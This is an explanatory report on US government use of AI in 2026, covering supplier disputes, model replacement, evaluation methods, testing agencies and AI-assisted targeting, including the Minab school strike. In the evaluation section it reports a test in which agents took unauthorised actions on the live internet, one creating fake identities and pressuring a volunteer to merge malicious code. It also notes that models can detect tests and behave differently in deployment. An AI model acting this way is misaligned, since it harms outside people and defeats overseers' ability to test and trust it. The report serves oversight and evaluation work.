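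NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This covers subcontractors too. Agency heads can end a contract "for convenience", which does not require the company to be at fault, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken its obligations and may make it liable for extra costs. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the provision as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

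It is debatable whether limits like Anthropic's break the rule. They were contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce. But the memorandum forbids companies to "prevent use" of a system as well as to disable it, and an official could argue that a contractual ban prevents use. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open whether the developer, the president, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. Horowitz also asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

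Ending a contract could deprive an agency of a model it needs. Agency heads may therefore grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. They must personally report each waiver to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. A year is long enough to replace most models if the agency starts at once, but an agency that counts on another waiver may have no alternative when the first one expires.

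### Preparing to swap models

US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, is building infrastructure that lets operators switch between models from any vendor or country. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said in the spring that operators might want "an open-source made-in-China model or something very boutique", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026 and is spending it on this infrastructure and on trials of commercial models. Congress may limit the choice of models, since the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would keep many Chinese products out of national security systems.

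Such a system usually has a gateway between the agency's applications and its models. Applications send requests to the gateway in one standard format, and the gateway translates them for whichever model is in use. The agency stores its data, access rules and logs outside the model so that it can keep them when it changes supplier. A replacement model also has to run on the chips available on that network.

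A gateway cannot make two models behave alike, so some of the work has to be done again.

| Part | What the agency must redo | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite instructions that the new model follows too loosely or too literally | The description of the task, and examples of good answers |
| Tools | Check that the new model chooses the right tool and fills in requests correctly | The tools and their permission checks |
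| Tests | Run them all again, since the new model will make different mistakes | The questions and the marked answers |
| Approvals | Get the authorising official to accept the risks of the new model | Evidence about the network, accounts and logging |
| Staff training | Teach users where the new model tends to fail | Habits of checking sources |

Even a new version from the same developer requires much of this. Developers must train a new Claude model to replace the old one, because they cannot update it as they would ordinary software. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before operational use.

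Suppose an agency has 40 applications, and each needs five days of work on prompts and tools and five days of testing. That makes 400 working days, or ten weeks for a team of eight. With four weeks for approval, replacing the model takes 14 weeks. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline would leave plenty of time, but a sudden withdrawal like the one in June would leave most of the applications idle for weeks.

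The agency could instead keep a second model ready for its five most urgent applications. At ten days each, this takes 50 days of work. If the agency has to do this three times a year as models change, that is 150 days, less than one full-time job. It should also send a little real work to the second model every week, because an unused backup may turn out to have an expired password or a broken data connection.

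### Open-weight models as a fallback

A second commercial supplier protects an agency from a dispute with one company, but a single government order could affect both. If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier can shut it off remotely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. An American agency that relies on open-weight models but cannot use Chinese ones might therefore be more than half a year behind in cyber work.

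Even a few months can make a large difference on the hardest tasks. In July the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an earlier version of the Chinese model. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component that the model exploited to run code of its choice | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
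| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer might have seen a smaller gap.

Kimi K3 would therefore have been a poor substitute for Mythos in finding and exploiting difficult flaws. But much defensive work, such as sorting logs, reviewing routine code and deciding which patches to install first, does not need a frontier model. An agency that lost its main model could use a weaker one for these tasks and save its experts' time for harder problems.

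The fallback also needs enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips, so Central Command's 28 would not be enough. Buying 64 chips would cost $3.2 million, excluding buildings and staff, at the previous section's assumed price of $400,000 per eight-chip server.

Governments can restrict open-weight models too. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones, and groups of technology companies lobbied for continued access to open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to keep lawfully obtained copies of the weights, and enough machines to run them, instead of relying on a website or hosted service. A stored copy would still work if the website closed, but a law could prohibit its use. The agency must also test the copy for hidden triggers and add its own safeguards,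 since it may have no supplier to help.

### States with no frontier developer

For most governments, every frontier model comes from abroad. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that other states cannot realistically expect to keep pace in training models. Costs grow with each generation of models, and a single training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

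They distinguish this from several kinds of independence that a state can afford. Their costs are rough orders of magnitude.

| Form of independence | What the state pays for | Cost | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Machines under national control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A guarantee of new frontier models, and usually its own chips |
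| Data and governance | Control over national data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Any computing power |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Frontier ability |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests, and people who can adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | A model, unless another country supplies one |

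The United Kingdom has taken this approach further. It is spending £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute can test models independently. Yet its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. Despite these efforts, British users lost access in June along with everyone else.

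Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend diplomacy as well as hardware. They say governments that depend on foreign models should seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. These governments should also encourage important organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback, and to practise switching between them. For many American allies, a supplier from a different producer country would be Chinese, which might create a worse security problem than it solves. Two American suppliers and a well-tested open-weight model may be more practical.

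The June restrictions may have been an aberration, since access began to return within weeks and American companies want foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case, but they expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They compare AI to satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis.

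A small state does not need to buy everything in the table at once. It could start with a few evaluators and enough rented computing power within its borders to run one open-weight model, then expand if the tests show the model is useful. Woodward and Rogoyski think spending on basic security, such as patching and better password control, would almost certainly protect such a state more in the near term than spending the same amount on training a model.

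## Testing models before and after deployment

A model that an agency has approved and connected may still be bad at the agency's work. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, reliability and failures. An agency needs evaluations to find out whether the model does a particular task well enough, how it fails or misbehaves, and what an adversary could do with it or a rival model. These questions need different tests because a model that can break into a simulated network may be poor at summarising foreign cables, and a model that summarises cables well may still leak them.

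### Does the model do the task well enough?

A customs intelligence unit might want a model to pick out shipping reports that suggest sanctions evasion. It should start by testing the model on past cases whose outcomes it knows, including difficult cases and many innocent ones. If the cases are public and older than the model, the model may have seen the answers in training. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, launched a platform in July 2026 that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

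The test should run the model with the same search tools and other software it will use in daily work, because even a good model will fail if the search tool gives it the wrong documents. For a human baseline, some analysts should do the same cases without the model, in the usual time. Others should do them with its help, since that is how staff will work. Graders should not know who or what produced each answer, and should count missed smugglers separately from false alarms.

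Suppose the model gets 85% of 200 cases right and the unaided analysts get 80%. The margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the model may be no better than the analysts. With 1,000 cases the margin falls to about three points, and the same five-point difference would be fairly convincing. The unit's report should give the number of cases, the versions of the model and scaffolding, the cost, and the results for each type of case, because a model that averages 85% could still miss every case involving one port.

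### How does it fail or misbehave?

In NSPM-11, the White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the system's intended use. The customs unit can test reliability by running ordinary cases many times, and robustness by adding blurred scans, a database that stops responding and documents with hidden instructions. It should also include vague requests. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous.

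Agents can also do things that nobody authorised. Testers check for this by giving the agent its usual tools in an isolated copy of the system, with fake secrets that it has no reason to touch. They should score the agent's actions from the system's logs, because its own account may be wrong. The human baseline is how often staff make the same kind of mistake and how much harm those mistakes do.

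The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), one agent created fake online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. As with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, the test put outsiders at risk, so testers should block outside connections at the network level.

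### How many runs are enough?

A test result with no failures means little unless the number of runs is also known. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%. This bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
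|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

An agency that wants to show a failure rate below 1% needs about 300 test runs with no failures. If it sees one failure, it needs about 475 runs in total. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because 2,000 analysts who each ask 20 questions a day would get 400 bad answers a day.

The runs must also be independent. Thirty runs on each of ten documents make 300 runs, but they mostly show how the model handles those ten documents. It is better to use 300 different documents, with one run on each.

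Testing is expensive when tasks are long. A simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, so 300 runs would cost about $25,500. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, an agency would need 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $2.55 million. Testing is therefore a poor way to rule out rare disasters, and denying the agent the permissions it would need to cause one is cheaper.

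### What could an adversary do with it?

Tests of dangerous abilities should assume a skilled attacker. Testers build the best scaffolding they can, allow plenty of computing power and switch off safeguards that an attacker might get around. UK AISI has the best-documented method for cyber work. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how it grades its short tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. The 70 tasks AISI uses to compare models over time include 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

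AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI counts completed steps as well as completed attacks, so it can measure progress even when every attempt fails.

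In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones". It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts.

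| Model on "The Last Ones" | Complete attacks, of 10 | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 | 22 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 2 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |

Ten attempts are enough to show that an attack is possible but not how often it will work. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even the rise from three successes to six between the older and newer versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still beat the older by at least that much almost a fifth of the time. Small differences on the short tasks are also too close to rank the models. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks and Mythos 68.6%.

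For an attacker, however, a low success rate may be good enough. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore worry about even one success, whereas an agency that wants to use a model is concerned about any failure.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. As the previous section described, they found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models.

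ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It gets partial credit for milestones such as making the program crash, so Kimi K3 scored 32% although it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. A report needs to include both Kimi K3's score and its failure to run code in order to show its lead over GLM-5.2 without making it look more dangerous than it was.

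Zero successes in 41 tasks gives an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate, by the same 3/*n* rule. The bound applies only to similar flaws, since all 41 were in one piece of software. The institutes could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they gave its overall cyber score a wider margin of error than the other models'. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

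CAISI had also tested earlier Chinese models. In late 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber work and mathematics. Such tests help show how quickly foreign developers are catching up, which matters for the warning systems described in a later section.

### Why real use can differ

A test may underestimate a model if the testers' scaffolding is weak or they stop too soon. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it did not tune its setup for them. An adversary with a few good engineers and a larger budget might get better results from the same models.

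A test can also overestimate a model's abilities. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and live incident response.

Some models can detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in deployment. Rosen and Covino list this problem among the main weaknesses of current evaluations, along with tests that soon become too easy and poor methods for measuring how a model is inclined to behave. Testers can make tests harder to detect by using real past tasks, realistic file names and the same logging as the live system. They should also compare test results with logs from actual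 use, because a large difference is a warning sign.

Testing therefore has to continue after deployment. The customs unit could have experts check 300 randomly chosen answers a month, or about 14 each working day. If they found no serious errors in a month, the upper bound would again be about 1%. The experts should separately check every answer that leads to a seizure or an arrest, since a random sample might include none of them. The unit should also hold back some of its original cases for retests after each change of model or scaffolding, so that nobody can tune the system to them.

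National security agencies may eventually get a better place to run such tests. The computing roadmap in NSPM-11 should include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum does not describe the range, but a useful one would have copies of classified networks and people defending them. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, but these may never become fully public because it calls for publication only "where appropriate".

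### Who does the testing now

Britain spends far more than the United States on its civilian tester. CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons agree fairly well once the loan is included.

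| Tester | Annual budget | Staff | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Just over 20 in 2025 | Little since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million, from the comparisons above | More than three times CAISI's | Regular results and methods |
| NSA | Secret | Secret | Its benchmark for frontier models is classified |

CAISI is small, but according to the Miami Herald it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its teams test models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, the security of agents, and how much AI helps people at work. But Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI also appears to have tested Mythos days before the Commerce Department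 restricted the model in June, but to have had little influence on the decision.

The administration removed one CAISI director within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. By the end of September CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its careers page listed six teams, none of which was hiring. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. CAISSI is small, so those three could be a large share of its leadership.

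Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd urged the White House to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI's joint report on Kimi K3 came out three weeks later, but in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

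Proposals to increase CAISI's budget vary because they assume it will do different work. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $26 million a year for a limited version of its current tasks. Rosen and Covino ask for $84 million and want CAISI to also test for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research. A House bill would provide $20 million, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the right amount is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios agreed that CAISI needs more money, partly because the private sector pays evaluators much more.

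### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June, three days before he signed NSPM-11, President Trump gave the NSA a central part in testing AI models. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

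The rest of the process has three stages:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, such as infrastructure operators, who get early access.

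The arrangement is voluntary, and the president ruled out using it to create a licensing system. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public release may come later. A month is long enough to run hundreds of existing tests but leaves little time to create new ones.

The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models", but Defense One could not confirm that companies had begun supplying them through the programme (*NSA wants access to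 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The White House told developers in August that it would not include open-weight models in pre-release testing. This is an odd gap, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model if a later test reveals a danger. CAISI can still test open-weight models after release, as it did with Kimi K3.

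In late September the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

### Should civilians or security agencies test?

Before the president signed the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were reportedly at odds over who should evaluate models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in May the White House cyber office discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, but he also wanted Commerce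 involved, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

The security agencies have knowledge and facilities that civilians lack. Testing whether a model could break into a military network requires secret details of that network. NSA hackers can also judge whether an attack is new, and they may be the only people who know that a foreign government already uses it. A public benchmark could show adversaries what the government fears and let developers train their models to pass. CAISI would need secure facilities to do the same work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

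In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue for starting with voluntary reviews at CAISI, which they think has the deepest AI expertise in government and is best placed to keep companies cooperating. They think security agencies have "a bias toward secrecy and centralized control" and struggle to adapt to commercial technology. If these agencies test in secret, companies and the public have few ways to challenge a mistake. The agencies might also persuade politicians to ban open-weight models simply because nobody had prepared a better way to assess them. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow a voluntary scheme.

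The NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, act as independent assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. This would be quicker than building new facilities for CAISI. The centres do not take money from AI developers, but the ones the paper names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the government.

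The need for secrecy is a good reason to hide test questions, but a weaker reason to hide every result. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 on both private and public benchmarks and published the scores. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and in 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. The British example suggests that a civilian body can lead while intelligence staff contribute knowledge that only they have. In the United States, CAISI could run the general tests and publish the results, and the NSA could add tests that depend on classified information.

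That division would work only if CAISI had enough money and independence. The Associated Press reported that some people think its move towards the White House could bring it more attention and funding, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Their concern is reasonable, because Cairncross, one of the two officials who would oversee the transferred staff, has said he wants American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice, and an honest evaluation could make that harder.

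## Using models in intelligence and military operations

An agency can learn from testing how often a model is wrong, but the people who use it every day have to judge whether a particular answer is wrong, sometimes within minutes.

Intelligence agencies want AI mainly because they collect far more than their staff can read. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* quotes William Adkins, second-in-command of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, as saying "we don't have enough humans to go through all this". The NSA uses AI to gather information on foreign governments, process languages, search networks for threats and monitor its own analysts, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group that complains the public knows little else about this work.

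The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The agency has not published measured gains. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the models' output will "always require that human to double-, triple-check" that the agency is complying with the law, ExecutiveGov reported.

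Other agencies have given figures for the time AI saves. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, Will reported. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Neither figure measures how often the information was right.

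### How an analyst uses a model

By 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of public and commercial data and answers follow-up questions. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA's technology chief advised treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend" because they can be insightful but also make things up.

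Suppose an analyst must find out whether a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst writes the question, confirms which collections the agency has legal authority to search for this purpose, and chooses which of them the model may search. The model turns the question into searches and picks 40 reports out of 2,000. The analyst then checks whether an expected source, such as port records, is missing. This check requires knowing what the agency normally collects on shipping.

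At three minutes each, the 40 reports take two hours to read, while all 2,000 would take 100 hours. But the model may have wrongly set aside some of the other 1,960. If the analyst reads 50 of those at random and finds none relevant, the 3/*n* rule from the previous section implies that up to 6% could still be relevant, or nearly 120 reports. Reading 300 and finding none relevant would take 15 hours and lower the limit to about 20 reports. Few analysts have time to do that for every question, but a team could do it once a month for each common type of search.

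The model next translates and summarises the 40 reports, with references. The analyst reads the original passage behind every claim the conclusion depends on, and a linguist checks the technical terms, since one word might cover both an ordinary industrial pump and one for enriching uranium. The analyst also has to know where each report came from, because a model may treat five reports that repeat the same informant as five separate pieces of evidence.

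The model can draft the assessment too, but the analyst decides how confident it should sound. An engineer who knows nuclear equipment should confirm that the cargo could do what the draft claims. A second analyst should look for an innocent explanation before the report goes to anyone who might act on it.

A mistake of this kind nearly caused a confrontation with China in 2026. American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the material. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story from CNN, which had four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The public account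 does not explain how officials found the error.

### How a military staff uses AI to propose targets

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It proposes targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage afterwards, according to Defense One (2026). To find targets, it compares public information with secret sources, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. Anthropic's Claude was an extra "reasoning layer" inside Maven during the Iran war, according to The Washington Institute. The table shows a typical sequence for a fixed target such as a building.

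| Step | What the software produces | What a person must check | Who checks, and what they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | A location and a description of what is there | That the description is right, and how old the evidence is | An imagery analyst who can compare new pictures with old ones |
| Validate | A file of supporting intelligence | That the site is a lawful military objective and not a protected place such as a hospital | A targeting officer and a lawyer who know the enemy's forces and the law of war |
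| Estimate harm | A map of nearby buildings and the likely damage | Who is there now | A civilian-harm specialist who knows local life, for example that Iranian schools open on Saturdays |
| Choose a weapon | A ranked list of options | Whether a smaller weapon or a different hour would reduce the harm | A weapons planner who knows each weapon's effects |
| Approve | A short summary | That the earlier checks took place, and that the expected harm is not excessive for the military gain | A commander who knows the purpose of the attack and the software's weaknesses |
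| Assess | An estimate of the damage | What the weapon hit and whom it hurt | Analysts who did not choose the target |

Checks at the first step matter most because everyone later relies on the description. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Maven has probably improved since then, but if analysts still misidentify about one object in six, a single human check will not catch every error.

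### How many people the checking takes

With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. After 38 days, they had struck more than 13,000. If the software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and each gets 30 minutes of review, the reviews take 500 hours of work, which would require about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. The table repeats this calculation with different assumptions.

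| Case | Hours of review a day | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, one 30-minute review each | 500 | 63 |
| The same, with two reviewers for each target | 1,000 | 125 |
| One reviewer each, plus a three-hour imagery comparison for one target in ten | 800 | 100 |
| 342 targets, the daily average over the 38 days, with one review each | 171 | 22 |

If the staff had only ten reviewers on the first day, each target would get less than five minutes. The number of people who reviewed the targets in Iran and the time they took are not publicly known. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time available for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that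 witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

Much of this work can happen before a war because buildings don't move. At 30 minutes each, three reviewers could examine 1,000 buildings in about 21 working days, then recheck only for recent changes when fighting looks likely. Mobile missile launchers need review on the day of the strike. Staff can also spend more time on riskier targets. Ten minutes for each of 800 straightforward targets and two hours for each of the 200 riskiest would take 533 hours, compared with 500 hours at 30 minutes per target. Staff should sort targets partly by the age of the evidence. If they sort only by a site's listed use, a school wrongly listed as a barracks will get the ten-minute review.

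The United States entered the war with fewer people working on reducing civilian harm. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that called for live maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm fell from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

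Civilian agencies face the same shortage. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. He would let them run alone only with minimal privileges, on networks the agency has analysed and monitors continuously, and with sound risk management. This is reasonable for much office computing, where narrow permissions limit the damage and staff can often undo a mistake. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so a military staff that lacks reviewers should approve fewer targets.

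### The strike on Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put it at 182. The American military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

Press reports, mostly based on anonymous officials, broadly agree that the intelligence was out of date, and describe several missed chances to correct it:

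- Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Specialists could have compared old and new images in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.
- An analyst had written a note saying that the site was a school. Targeting staff missed it because the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder.
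- The targeting platform contained alerts to verify old intelligence again. Officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Some reports blame over-reliance on AI, whereas Semafor's sources blame people. If the accounts of the note and the alerts are right, a better model would not have helped much unless someone had also connected the databases and made the alerts harder to ignore. AI may still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them, since Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. A reviewer who saw only the old data would also have had little reason to doubt it.

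Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in the strike.

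The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, nine months after the strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. According to a CNN story in Egypt Independent, an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Without the findings, other commands cannot tell which of the reported failures they share.

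Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some experts favour automatically checking each target against public services such as Google Maps and sending mismatches to a person. This could work well for schools and hospitals, because the public map is independent of the military database. A second model that reads the same outdated database would probably repeat the error.

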